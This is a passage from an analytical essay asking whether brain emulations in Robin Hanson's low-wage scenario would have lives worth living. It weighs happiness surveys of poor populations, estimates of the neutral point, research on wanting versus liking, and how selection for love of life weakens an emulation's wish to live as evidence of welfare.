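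The main weakness of these surveys is that their questions allow only yes or no answers. Suppose someone laughs with friends in the morning, enjoys most of the day and spends an hour of the evening in severe pain. They would say yes to smiling and enjoyment, and could truthfully deny being in pain for a lot of the day. *Study Diener et al. (2018)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes how psychologists turned such answers from 1.47 million people in 160 nations into a balance of feelings. They took the average of two positive answers and subtracted the average of three negative ones, for sadness, depression and anger. A person who says yes to both positive questions and, of the negative ones, only to sadness scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, however deep the sadness was. Positive scores for most people therefore don't show that the pleasure in their day outweighed the pain.

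### How poor people rate their lives

Poor people's lives look worse when interviewers ask for an overall rating. In its main question, Gallup asks people which step they stand on if a ladder runs from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. In 2022, no country with a national income below $4,500 per person averaged above 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged over 7.

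Poor people also tend to be dissatisfied with their standard of living. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) compares answers to Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2008 with national incomes and finds that satisfaction was generally lower in poorer countries. Max Roser, who wrote it, uses this to argue against the romantic idea that life on very little is just as enjoyable. But people can dislike their standard of living and still smile a lot and have lives worth living, so Roser's evidence does not refute Hanson, who accepts that poor lives are less good than rich ones.

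The influential 1996 review *Most People Are Happy* reported that average well-being was above neutral in 86 per cent of the 43 nations with representative samples. It allowed for a possible exception in very poor societies, which matter most to Hanson's argument.

For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, worked in brothels or slept on the street. A blog post, *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), quotes the results from the book *Authentic Happiness*. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average life satisfaction of Calcutta's poor was 1.93, just below the midpoint, while students at Calcutta University averaged 2.43. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, these averages are about 4.7 and 7.2.

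Yet the same people were satisfied with every specific area of life the interviewers asked about. Their ratings averaged 2.50 for family, 2.55 for food and 2.12 for income, which was the lowest. Their overall rating was below the midpoint, so they evidently did not reach it by averaging the parts. Whether a study puts them above or below the midpoint therefore depends on whether it asks about areas of life or life as a whole.

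Biswas-Diener writes in *It's Bliss In Belgachia* that the research supports neither the romantic picture of the "noble poor" nor the view that money alone brings happiness. He attributes much of the satisfaction he found to relationships, including those of sex workers with their children and with one another. The sample is too small to represent Calcutta or the world's poor, but it is unusually relevant here because the people in it lived in a city and had to buy most of what they needed, as emulations would.

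Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) got more cheerful results in a much larger study, *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*. They surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. Most lived by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and only 64 per cent of households received any cash during the study. Interviewers asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives, "considering all aspects", from 0 to 10. The average across sites was 6.8, and four sites averaged above 8, as high as the richest countries in Gallup's poll.

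Average scores differed greatly between sites. Farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala averaged 8.6, while farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, averaged 5.1. Mongolian herders in China's Ordos Desert owned more goods per person than anyone else in the study but averaged only 5.3. Household wealth explained about 5 per cent of the variation between individuals, while a model that also included their village explained 35 per cent. Something about these places mattered more than money, but the survey was not designed to find out what. Galbraith and his co-authors suggest social support and trust, which earlier research has linked to satisfaction.

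Part of the gap with Gallup comes from the wording of the question. People usually give higher numbers when asked how satisfied they are than when asked to place themselves on a ladder between the best and worst possible lives. Galbraith and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found a difference of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and they found a difference of 1.0 in the latest data for the same countries. Even a 1.0-point difference is too small to explain averages above 8.

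They also checked whether the interviewers' explanations had affected the answers. The four sites where interviewers gave examples of a satisfying or unsatisfying life averaged 5.8, while the other fifteen averaged 7.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few sites, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

The more serious problem for Hanson's purposes is that people with little cash can still live above bare subsistence. Galbraith and colleagues compare their income estimates with an older survey of 33 tropical communities. Adults there earned an average of $505 a year from wages and business, but $1,852 once researchers counted the value of crops, livestock and what people gathered from the forest. A family with little money can have a comfortable margin if it has land, animals and a river, but an emulation on a subsistence wage would have almost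 no margin. Calcutta's slums are the closer comparison, and the ratings there were lower.

### Where people put the neutral point

Whether a score of 4.7 out of 10 indicates a life worth living depends on which score corresponds to the neutral level. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* calls that score the neutral point.

Economists who compare saving lives with improving them need a figure for the point at which life is as bad as death, and the British Treasury's guidance uses 2. It comes from an unpublished study by Peasgood and colleagues, in which 75 people in the United Kingdom said how many years in poor condition they would exchange for fewer years in good condition. In this method, called a time trade-off, a state counts as being as bad as death if people would give up all their time in it.

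*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects this figure and seven others from surveys that are mostly unpublished. The eight estimates range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82.

| What people answered | Neutral point (0–10) | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| At what point life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 in Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 in the UK |
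| Time trade-offs (Peasgood) | 2.00 | 75 in the UK |
| Which policies to prefer, when they save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| At what level they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably in the UK |
| Which policies to prefer, when they save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| Where satisfied and dissatisfied balance | 5.30 | 128 in the UK |
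| What level is minimally acceptable for an extra year of life | 6.05 | 101, probably in the UK |

The average of 2.82 is not much use, because it mixes answers to different questions. When researchers mention death or whether life is worth living, people choose a number between about 0.5 and 2.5. When researchers ask where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, people choose the middle of the scale. The Happier Lives Institute got 1.26 and 5.30 from the same pilot survey just by changing the question. More answers to both questions would make each number more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

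The lowest figure, 0.56, comes from the only African sample, 70 people in Ghana and Kenya. If people there do place the neutral point that low, very few of them have lives not worth living by their own standard. But the sample is small, and respondents were asked when life is worse than dying, so fear of death or religious belief may have lowered their answers.

The survey in Brazil, China and the United Kingdom found almost the same neutral point for dying (2.39) as for non-existence (2.54). This similarity may not show that continuing a life and starting one require the same standard, because respondents were choosing between policies that affect others, and some may have understood "non-existence", an unfamiliar idea, as death.

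Dupret and Plant explain why no figure is obviously right. If the neutral point is 0, even a life of constant agony can't be bad, because nobody can report a number below 0. If it is 5, extending the lives of the many people who rate theirs below 5 would harm them. Any number in between looks arbitrary. They suggest that the answer depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the neutral point on a happiness scale should be 5, provided 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. If welfare is a person's own judgment of their life, people may be entitled to decide where the neutral point lies. A neutral point of 5 for happiness might be compatible with one of 2 for life satisfaction, because a life satisfaction of 2 could be the level at which people expect to feel neither happy nor unhappy on balance.

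The data from the 19 small-scale societies show how much this choice matters. Galbraith and colleagues report the average and spread of scores at each site. If the scores at each site roughly follow a bell curve, the following shares of the 2,966 people scored above each neutral point.

| Neutral point | Approximate share of people above it | Sites with an average above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | over 99% | 19 of 19 |
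| 1.26 | 99% | 19 of 19 |
| 2.82 | 98% | 19 of 19 |
| 5.30 | 70% | 15 of 19, with 2 level |
| 6.05 | 51% | 12 of 19 |

The percentages are rough because real scores are whole numbers and bunch together at some sites. At Kumbungu in Ghana, the scores varied so little that nearly everyone must have answered 5 or 6. Moving the neutral point between 1 and 3 hardly changes the result because so few people score that low, but raising it from just under 3 to just over 5 reclassifies more than a quarter of these lives from worth living to not worth living.

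The conclusion for Calcutta depends even more on which neutral point is used. Poor people there averaged about 4.7, which is well above the neutral points people give when asked about death but below those they give when asked about satisfaction.

Hanson's claim that most poor people's lives are worth living holds up well if people's willingness to go on living sets the neutral point. If the neutral point is instead the midpoint of the scale, the claim probably still holds for the small-scale societies but looks doubtful for the slums. His stronger claim, that most of these lives are "well" worth living, holds only if the neutral point is near the bottom of the scale. If it is 2, for example, a life rated 5 is three points above neutral.

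### Hours people would rather skip

Researchers can ask people about one stretch of life at a time instead of asking them to judge the whole. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed one such measure, the U-index (U for "unpleasant"), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (2006). People divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or having lunch, and rate how strongly they felt various emotions in each. An episode is unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it was negative. The U-index is the share of waking time that a person spends in unpleasant episodes.

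This measure has an important advantage over averages. Someone who uses high numbers for everything will still put their feelings in the same order, so the U-index can come out right even when people use the scale differently. Its weakness is that it ignores how bad an unpleasant hour is. Let U be the share of time a person spends in unpleasant episodes, b the average badness of those episodes and g the average goodness of the rest. Their experience is good on balance if

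(1 − U)g > Ub.

If a person spends a fifth of their time in unpleasant episodes, their experience is good on balance unless those episodes are more than four times as bad as the others are good. The emulation in the earlier example has ten slightly unpleasant hours out of sixteen, so its U-index is 0.625.

Among 909 working women in Texas, commuting and paid work had some of the highest U-index scores, and socialising had one of the lowest. This sample is too narrow to represent all people, but the pattern matters for a population that works most of the time.

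William MacAskill describes a different approach in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked people what they were doing and whether they would skip it if they could. On average, people would have skipped about 40 per cent of their day. By the same arithmetic, life is still good on balance if the skipped hours are less than 1.5 times as bad as the others are good. When the researchers took intensity into account, the good outweighed the bad for most participants.

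Wanting to skip an hour is also an imperfect sign that it feels bad. Someone meeting a friend's train may want to skip a comfortable wait because they look forward to seeing the friend. Someone else might refuse to skip a painful hour at a dying parent's bedside. On a hedonic account, the wait is neutral or better and the hour at the bedside is bad, so the skipping test gets both wrong. The test does better on a preference account, where an hour's value depends on what people want from it.

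MacAskill also commissioned a survey in the United States and India that asked people whether they would live their lives again and whether their lives contained more happiness than suffering. In both countries, only a minority thought their lives contained more suffering. These answers depend on memory, and the question about repeating a life has the problem Smuts identified, since a person can decline to repeat a good life.

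### Long hours and enjoyment of work

If emulations work twelve hours a day, as Hanson expects, and are awake for sixteen, they have one hour of leisure for every three hours of work. If work felt even mildly bad, each hour of leisure would have to be three times as good as an hour of work was bad to make up for it. How work feels therefore matters more for emulations than it does for us.

The evidence on how people feel while working is mostly discouraging. In *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2017), Alex Bryson and George MacKerron analysed more than a million responses from people in the United Kingdom who reported how they felt and what they were doing when a phone app prompted them at random moments. People were less happy during paid work than during any of the other 39 activities listed except being ill in bed. But this only ranks the activities, so work may still be pleasant despite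 its low position. The participants also chose to download the app and owned a smartphone when many people did not, so they were not a representative sample of workers.

An older study, *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), points the other way. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre signalled 78 workers at random times for a week and collected reports of their experience. The workers were more often in "flow", a state in which a demanding task fully engages a person's skills, at work than in their free time. Yet they also wished more often at work that they were doing something else. Whether work was the better part of their week therefore depends on whether it is judged by their reports of absorption and concentration or by what they wanted at the time.

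The best recent evidence on working hours comes from trials of a four-day week. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (2025), by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations for six months after their hours fell without a cut in pay. The employees reported less burnout, greater job satisfaction and better mental health, while staff at twelve comparison companies did not improve in the same way. But employers volunteered for the trial, and employees who liked the new schedule had a reason to report good results.

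These trials compare a normal week with a slightly shorter one. Hanson's twelve-hour days would come to 84 hours over seven days, far outside the range the trials tested. The results suggest that longer hours make people feel worse, but not that an 84-hour week would make a life worse than neutral. The researchers also didn't study people whom employers had chosen for their love of the job, as employers of emulations could do.

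### What high ratings leave open

Every comparison so far assumes that a 7 in Guatemala means about the same as a 7 in Zimbabwe. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, reviews the evidence and concludes that any differences in how people use these scales are probably too small to change many practical conclusions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), another working paper from the centre, reports experiments on how people use scales and recalculates more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers. Moderate departures from an evenly spaced scale rarely changed whether something had a positive or negative effect on well-being, but they made comparisons of the sizes of different effects unreliable.

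Neither paper shows that the neutral point is the same for everyone. Suppose a person with welfare w reports a score of r = a + mw, where m is positive and a is the score they would give a neutral life. Most research on well-being is about what makes r go up or down. For that, a doesn't matter, because it cancels out when we subtract one of a person's scores from another. But a person's life is worth living only if r is greater than a, so our question depends heavily on a. If Guatemalan farmers would give a neutral life a 6 and Zimbabwean farmers would give it a 3, average scores of 8.6 in Guatemala and 5.1 in Zimbabwe are about the same distance above neutral.

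The risk is greater with unfamiliar cultures. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found average life satisfaction only slightly above neutral, and many of those who said they were satisfied gave no detailed reason. It warns that researchers may be imposing Western ideas of happiness on people who do not share them. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, which includes a foraging people in Tanzania, calls the data on traditional societies remarkably scarce.

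Surveys also miss some of the people whose lives are most likely to be bad. Gallup interviews people aged 15 and over. Galbraith and colleagues interviewed only heads of households, left out villages with fewer than 20 households, and avoided those with large aid projects. People too ill to talk rarely appear in any sample, and nobody can interview a child who died of hunger or disease. Suppose that of every 100 people born in a poor village, 30 die in childhood after short, painful lives that were not worth living, and that 95 per cent of the survivors have lives worth living. A survey of adults will report 95 per cent, but the true share is about 67 per cent. This weakens Hanson's appeal to the human past much more than it weakens his forecast, since few emulations would die of childhood disease.

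Finally, a high rating does not guarantee that good experience outweighs bad. Benatar would attribute much of a high rating to people adapting to their circumstances and comparing themselves with their neighbours. Biswas-Diener and Diener give a more direct reason for caution in *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*. They interviewed 186 homeless people in Calcutta, in Fresno, California, and in a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was positive in Calcutta and slightly negative in both American groups. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Biswas-Diener & Diener (2006)*, gives their average balance of feelings as +0.46 in Calcutta, −0.24 in Fresno and +0.67 in Portland. The Portland campers had the best feelings of the three groups but were slightly dissatisfied with their lives, so a forecaster's estimate of their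 well-being would depend on which measure was available.

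## What an emulation's wish to live, or to be copied, proves

Emulations would be copies of people who agreed to be copied and could do the work, not a random sample of the people in these surveys. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson treats their agreement as a good sign for their welfare. He writes that falling pay would not be bad from the point of view of the emulations who copied themselves most, because their choice shows that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children.

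### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

To make his argument, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, her job and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch.

1. She agrees if she decides that the copy would consider its life worth living, or "better to have existed than not".
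2. The copy can earn a lawyer's wage, so her decision depends on whether that wage, plus interest on any starting money, covers some minimum standard of living.
3. If the wage is far enough above the minimum, nobody has to pay for the copy. It can borrow the price of its hardware and still find life worth living while it repays the loan.
4. Each new copy competes for legal work, so the wage drops. Lawyers with a high minimum stop copying themselves, and those with a low minimum carry on.
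5. Copying stops when the wage is close to the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of that one person.

Hanson allows that most emulations might reject this reasoning. A few who accept it are enough to lower wages, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

Suppose three emulated lawyers will each copy themselves until the yearly wage falls to $40,000, $15,000 and $5,000 respectively. As copying drives the wage down, the first two stop and the third continues until it reaches $5,000. She judges that her last copy is only just worth creating, and her earlier copies now earn the same wage, so their lives are no better. If she is right, almost everyone in the profession is at the neutral level.

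They could do better if hardware costs stop wages from falling first. If hardware and energy cost $8,000 a year, no copy can keep running on $5,000, so the wage stays at or above $8,000, which is more than the third lawyer needs to find life worth living. Hanson calls these two stopping points limits of values and limits of subsistence. Only at the subsistence limit would the typical copy's life be clearly above neutral by its original's standard.

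Even a sincere original can agree to a copy whose life is not worth living. The lawyer in Hanson's example is neutral about having copies, but Hanson notes that a real lawyer might want their company or fear their competition. If she rates the copy's welfare at −2 but values its company at 3, she may still agree.

She may also be wrong about what the copy needs, and competition favours people who underestimate it. Suppose a hundred lawyers would each need $20,000 a year for a life at the neutral level, but their estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $4,000. The most optimistic of them will typically set her minimum at about $10,000. She then makes most of the copies, and their lives are not worth living. Experience should correct some of this, because copies who have lived on $10,000 will decide whether to make more. It will not correct lasting mistakes,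 such as a habit of remembering bad years as good ones.

### What selection does to the evidence

Hanson wrote that few people who would make productive emulations would now work for subsistence wages, and that this would limit the population if values stayed fixed. But he expected copying to change which values were common. As wages dropped, the people who multiplied would be those who "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since their copies would be the most likely to repay.

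This is the process that worried Armstrong when he put "unhappy life-loving uploads" in the title of his 2012 post. If copying favours love of life, it could fill the world with people who love life whether or not they are happy. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a credence, makes the problem more exact. Let G mean that a life is worth living and L that the person living it wants to go on. Then

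P(G | L) = P(L | G)P(G) / [P(L | G)P(G) + P(L | not G)P(not G)].

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts with a credence of 0.5 that a life is worth living. Among people in general, 98 per cent of those with lives worth living want to go on, and so do 80 per cent of the others. On learning that someone wants to live, the forecaster's credence becomes

0.98 × 0.5 / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

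An emulation's wish to live is weak evidence that its life is worth living, because the wish is also very common among people whose lives are bad. If selection raises the share who want to live to 99.9 per cent of emulations with good lives and 99 per cent of those with bad lives, a forecaster who starts with a credence of 0.5 that an emulation's life is worth living should raise it only to 0.502 on learning of the wish. If both shares reach 100 per cent, the credence stays at 0.5.

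It also matters how selection produces a population in which everyone wants to live. The original rates would arise if 80 per cent of people want to live whatever their lives are like, 18 per cent want to live only if life is good, and 2 per cent never want to. Take a thousand such people, half of each kind with good lives. If employers refuse to copy the 110 who do not want to live, 490 of the remaining 890 have good lives, which is again 55 per cent. Asking the 890 whether they want to live adds nothing, since they all do, but the forecaster should still start from 0.55 because the employers have excluded more bad lives than good ones.

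That small gain disappears once wages fall. People who want to live only when life is good stop copying themselves as soon as their copies' lives would be worse than neutral. People who want to live regardless keep copying themselves and come to dominate the population. They would say they want to live whether conditions were good or bad, so the forecaster has to rely on other evidence about their conditions. The selection itself doesn't show that their lives are bad.

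### What would count as evidence against

In a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, one participant asked whether an average year of an emulation's life in Hanson's scenario would be worth more than nothing. The participant thought it meant little that emulations would want to be alive, since researchers could make mice want painful brain stimulation. The same person described days that were miserable 95 per cent of the time and bearable for the rest, yet seemed acceptable afterwards. This raises the question of whether wanting more such days means valuing misery.

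Someone replied that wanting to live was imperfect evidence of a life worth living, but still some evidence. It would be stronger evidence if emulations wanted more copies of themselves and wanted to run faster, and emulations who wanted neither would probably be rare. A good objection was that if these wishes are evidence that life is worth living, their absence should be evidence that it isn't, yet it was hard to imagine a population explosion in which nobody wanted copies, because emulations who wanted them would multiply however miserable they were.

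The objection is correct about probability. At the unselected rates, 2 per cent of people with good lives do not want to live, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Learning that a person does not want to live should therefore lower the forecaster's credence that the person's life is good from 0.5 to about 0.09. A refusal is much more informative than a wish to continue, and selection removes the people who would refuse.

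One answer in the thread was that the lives would be less likely to be worth living if most emulations turned out to be slaves whose owners copied them at will. High wages could also be evidence that the lives are bad. If hardware is cheap, wages stay far above its cost, and no law or cartel explains the gap, then capable emulations must be turning down the chance to copy themselves, possibly because they think the copies' lives would be bad. We would learn much less from wages falling to the cost of hardware, since one lawyer willing to be copied many times could push lawyers' wages down that far.

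Wanting to run faster is also ambiguous. An emulation might enjoy having more experience in each calendar year, or it might need the speed to keep its job.

### Wanting without liking

The remark about mice relates to an established line of research in neuroscience. Until the late 1980s, most psychologists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues also believed that liking something and wanting it necessarily went together, until experiments on rats changed their minds.

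The experiments needed a sign of pleasure that did not depend on what the animal chose. Rats, apes and human infants all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without making them seem to like it more. People given drugs that suppress dopamine report wanting a reward less, but they don't report liking it less.

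Addiction can follow a similar pattern. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to reminders of the drug, so they want it more without enjoying it more. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, yet kept pressing the cocaine button more. Their behaviour in this case was a poor guide even to what they consciously wanted.

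An animal can also want something painful. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made neurons in rats' central amygdala, a region that helps give importance to rewards and threats, respond to laser light. They turned on the laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Over three days these rats averaged about 14 shocks a day, compared with 1.75 for control rats, who soon stayed away. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the rod, the stimulated rats climbed over it and touched the rod ten to twelve times in twenty minutes. With the laser off, their contacts fell to two or three a day.

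About 40 per cent of the rats would not work for the laser by itself, yet they sought out the rod nearly as often as the others. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the laser felt good enough to make up for the shocks. In an earlier experiment, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, found that the same kind of stimulation could make rats pursue only sugar or only cocaine, depending on which one it was paired with. However, the stimulated rats in the later study seldom tried to bury the rod the way frightened rats do, so the laser may also have changed how threatening the shocks seemed.

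These findings matter for emulations because employers and lenders can observe only what an emulation does. They would copy a mind that took on work eagerly and kept at it, but a mind could do that because it strongly wanted to, without enjoying it. If welfare depends only on how good or bad experiences feel, the mind's eagerness would then be poor evidence of its welfare.

But an emulation's considered wish to live is unlike a rat's attraction to a rod. A reminder can trigger the kind of wanting that Berridge studies, and a change in brain state can end it, while a wish to live can persist through many moods and withstand reflection. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that exceptions often involve addiction or artificial interference with dopamine systems. An unaltered copy of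 a healthy person should therefore start with the usual connection between wanting and liking. The research shows that this connection can break, but doesn't estimate how often competition would break it.

### Wishes that fit the circumstances

People can also come to want less because they can get less. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences and illustrated them with Aesop's fox, who decides the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that judging welfare by whether people's wishes are satisfied can hide deprivation, because people in lasting hardship often learn not to want what they have no chance of getting.

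Suppose an emulation starts out wanting six hours of leisure a day and friends outside its team. After decades of twelve-hour days, it wants only interesting work, and it gets plenty. More of its wishes are now met, but it isn't clear that its life has improved. Not every such change is suspect. Someone who can no longer run may take up swimming, come to love it and be right to say that life is good again. We could test for the difference by restoring the lost option. If the emulation could have its leisure and friends without penalty, tried them for a while and still went back to work, we would have more reason to trust what it says it wants.

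Selection can fill a population with people who want little without changing anyone's mind. The lawyer who needed $40,000 stops making copies rather than accept $5,000, and copies of someone who always loved hard work replace her. Deprivation did not shape those copies' tastes, so they could pass the test of a restored option, and the usual objection about adaptive preferences does not apply to them. Their lack of complaints is still little evidence of how most people would find the conditions, but it is no particular reason to think that these copies misjudge their own lives.

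Hanson's scenario would probably contain both processes. He expects investors to look for pliable values as well as extreme ones. He thinks values would keep changing after the least demanding people had taken over, as emulations aged or adjusted to extreme circumstances. People chosen for their pliability would be especially prone to adaptive preferences.

### The original, the copy and the owner

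An original deciding whether to make a copy knows far more than a parent deciding whether to have a child, because the copy starts with the original's memories and tastes. The lawyer also has to consider whether a life is worth starting. The 56-year-old translator didn't want to die but would have refused the lawyer's offer. In an unselected population, agreeing to be copied should therefore be better evidence than wanting to live, but selection also acts most directly on this choice.

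The original's interests can also differ from the copy's. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter pointed out that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy. These would most obviously be egoists who do not identify with their copies, and the commenter thought there were many such people today. Such a person's consent shows that the deal is good for the original.

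Making the original agree before she knows which of the two she will be does not fix this if the original's own life will still be very good. If the original's life is worth +100 and the copy's −20, an even chance of being either has an expected value of +40, so an egoist would still agree. The original should instead ask whether she would choose the copy's life for certain over a life with no welfare.

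Someone can also refuse to be copied for reasons that have little to do with how bad the copy's life would be. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* states a preference for having the largest possible proportion of one's future selves be happy, not for having more of them. Adding a copy whose life was barely worth living would lower that proportion. A person with this view would make few copies at Hanson's wages, while someone who valued every additional life above neutral would make as many as possible. After a few rounds of copying, nearly everyone would favour it, because those with doubts would have left few copies.

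The copy can give its own view only after it exists, when it already has the original's attachments and may owe money for its hardware. If it regrets being created, it can still decline to make further copies, but only if copies control their own files. If a firm controls them, it might get an original's consent when lawyers earn $40,000 and keep making copies after the wage has fallen to $5,000, giving those copies a different life from the one the original agreed to.

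Emulations copied through theft may not have given any relevant consent. Hanson warns that an emulation who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". The original's wishes are no evidence that these copies' lives are good, and the copies' owners would have a strong reason to make them say they were content.

### In defence of the wish

On a preference account, a wish can be part of what makes a life good rather than a sign of some other good, so it doesn't matter that competition explains why the wish is common. Natural selection probably explains much of our own attachment to life too, and few of us think that makes the attachment worthless. If an emulation understands its life and prefers it to a life with no welfare, a preference theorist can say that its life is worth living even if most of its hours are unpleasant. On this view,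 the lawyer's agreement would be strong evidence, as long as she knew what her copy's life would be like and wasn't trading its interests for her own.

The defence supports Hanson less if he means that the lives are pleasant, because he then needs a reason to expect selection to favour pleasure. One possible reason is that happiness helps people work, which *Superintelligence 18* lists among Nick Bostrom's considerations about whether emulations would be happy working all the time. A participant in the LessWrong exchange observed that making miserable workers a bit happier doesn't seem to make them less productive today. If happier minds earn more, they can buy more copies, so the competition that lowers pay should also make the population happier.

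Hanson's 1994 account of the long run makes this plausible up to a point. He expects selection to favour emulations that get the best long-term return from their spending, including spending on leisure, and to remove "frills" that do not pay for themselves. He does not expect it to make emulations as poor as possible. An hour with friends would survive if it made the next day's work better. But competition would reward improvements in mood only until the next one cost more than it earned, and that point could come before life as a whole rose above neutral.

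Commenters under *Superintelligence 18* also disagreed about how much selection low wages would require. One argued that little would be necessary if large fractions of people would agree to have copies work for low wages. The typical emulation would then be much like an ordinary willing person, and rates such as 98 and 80 per cent might still roughly apply. But Hanson said in 1994 that few productive people would work at subsistence level, though his later picture of beautiful surroundings without hunger or illness might attract more of them. Employers would still select strongly for skill. If a thousand people out of about ten billion supply most of the copies, they are one in ten million, and they could be unusual in many ways that nobody meant to select for.

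### Better questions to ask an emulation

An observation would be more useful if people with good lives and people with bad lives produced it at very different rates, even after selection. If 80 per cent of emulations with good lives gave a certain answer and only 20 per cent of the others did, hearing it would raise the forecaster's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. It would take seven independent observations as weak as the unselected wish to live to do the same. Seven copies of one lawyer would not provide seven independent observations, because copies that share her temperament will tend to share her bias.

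One improvement would be to ask a question that doesn't involve death. *My attitude towards death* (2022) distinguishes two reasons for wanting to avoid death, fear of death and love of life, and describes them as feeling very different. Fear dominated in the writer's childhood and was not closely linked to missing any particular part of life. Only love of life suggests that the life contains something good.

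Operators could tell the two apart by making the skipping question that researchers have asked humans a real choice for the emulation, offering to pause it and guaranteeing to restart it. Suppose its work will get done either way and its friends will pause with it. If it would give up something it values to skip most of its ordinary days, those days are probably unpleasant, and if it would give up something to live through them, they probably aren't. The offer should cover many ordinary days rather than one important one.

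Emulations in Hanson's scenario might fear death less than humans do. He expects selection to favour those who regard the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. If such an emulation chose to go on living, fear would be a less likely explanation than it is for a human. But if a recent backup existed, its willingness to end would be weaker evidence that its life was not worth living, since it might expect to lose only an afternoon's memories.

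Interviewers could also question copies that have nothing to gain or lose from their answers. A copy has a reason to sound cheerful if it expects a complaint to lose its siblings work, and a reason to sound miserable if it expects a complaint to win them more leisure. An interviewer could pick saved copies at random, guarantee that nobody would trace an answer to its lineage, and promise each copy the same future whatever it said. Asking about the previous hour as well as life as a whole would help, because a mind that competition selected for loving life might still report accurately that it was bored or its back hurt.

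Emulations could answer honestly and still be wrong if they wanted things without liking them. To find out, researchers would need a measure of pleasure that did not rely on choices, like the lip-licking that indicates when rats enjoy a taste. They could test the measure first in ordinary humans, since competition has not filtered their reports, and then look for the same reactions in emulations at work. If an archive held people whom employers had never copied, researchers could also restart some of them and ask for a few volunteers to live as the typical emulation does for a week. If the volunteers enjoyed the week, selection for loving life would be a much less likely explanation for the workers' contentment, though their disliking it would not prove that the usual workers disliked it too.

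## How emulated lives would differ from human ones, and whether they would be felt

The people in the surveys and trials described earlier had bodies and families, and most had the right to quit their jobs. Emulations would start with human minds but live in unusual situations, and engineers might also change those minds. The table lists the main adjustments to the human baseline.

| Difference from human lives | Direction | Mechanism | Strength of support |
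|---|---|---|---|
| No hunger, disease or unwanted pain, and beautiful surroundings | Up | Bodies and scenery are software and cost little | Strong that it is possible, weaker that every owner would provide it |
| Workers who like their work | Up | Employers copy people who take to the job | Moderate |
| Little leisure | Down | An idle hour uses as much hardware as a working one | Strong for long hours, weak for how bad they feel |
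| Frequent ending of copies | Down or neutral | A fresh copy can be cheaper than a rested one | Strong for how often, disputed for how bad |
| Faulty early emulations | Down | Builders learn by running imperfect models | Strong, though perhaps for a small share of lives |
| Theft and abuse | Down | One stolen file can supply any number of workers | Weak on how common it would be |
| Altered minds | Either | Engineers can change mood, drive and attention directly | Weak |

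### Comfort and working hours

An emulation would feel hunger or toothache only if the software sent its brain those signals. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson adds that poverty would hurt less than it does now, because most emulations would be equally poor. He also expects the jobs left to them after automation to be at least modestly challenging.

The size of this improvement depends on the human group we start from. The upward adjustment should be large if we start from the slums of Calcutta, and much smaller if we start from British office workers, who already avoid most of the hunger and grime. A commenter under *Superintelligence 18* made the related point that the benefit of avoiding such miseries has an upper limit.

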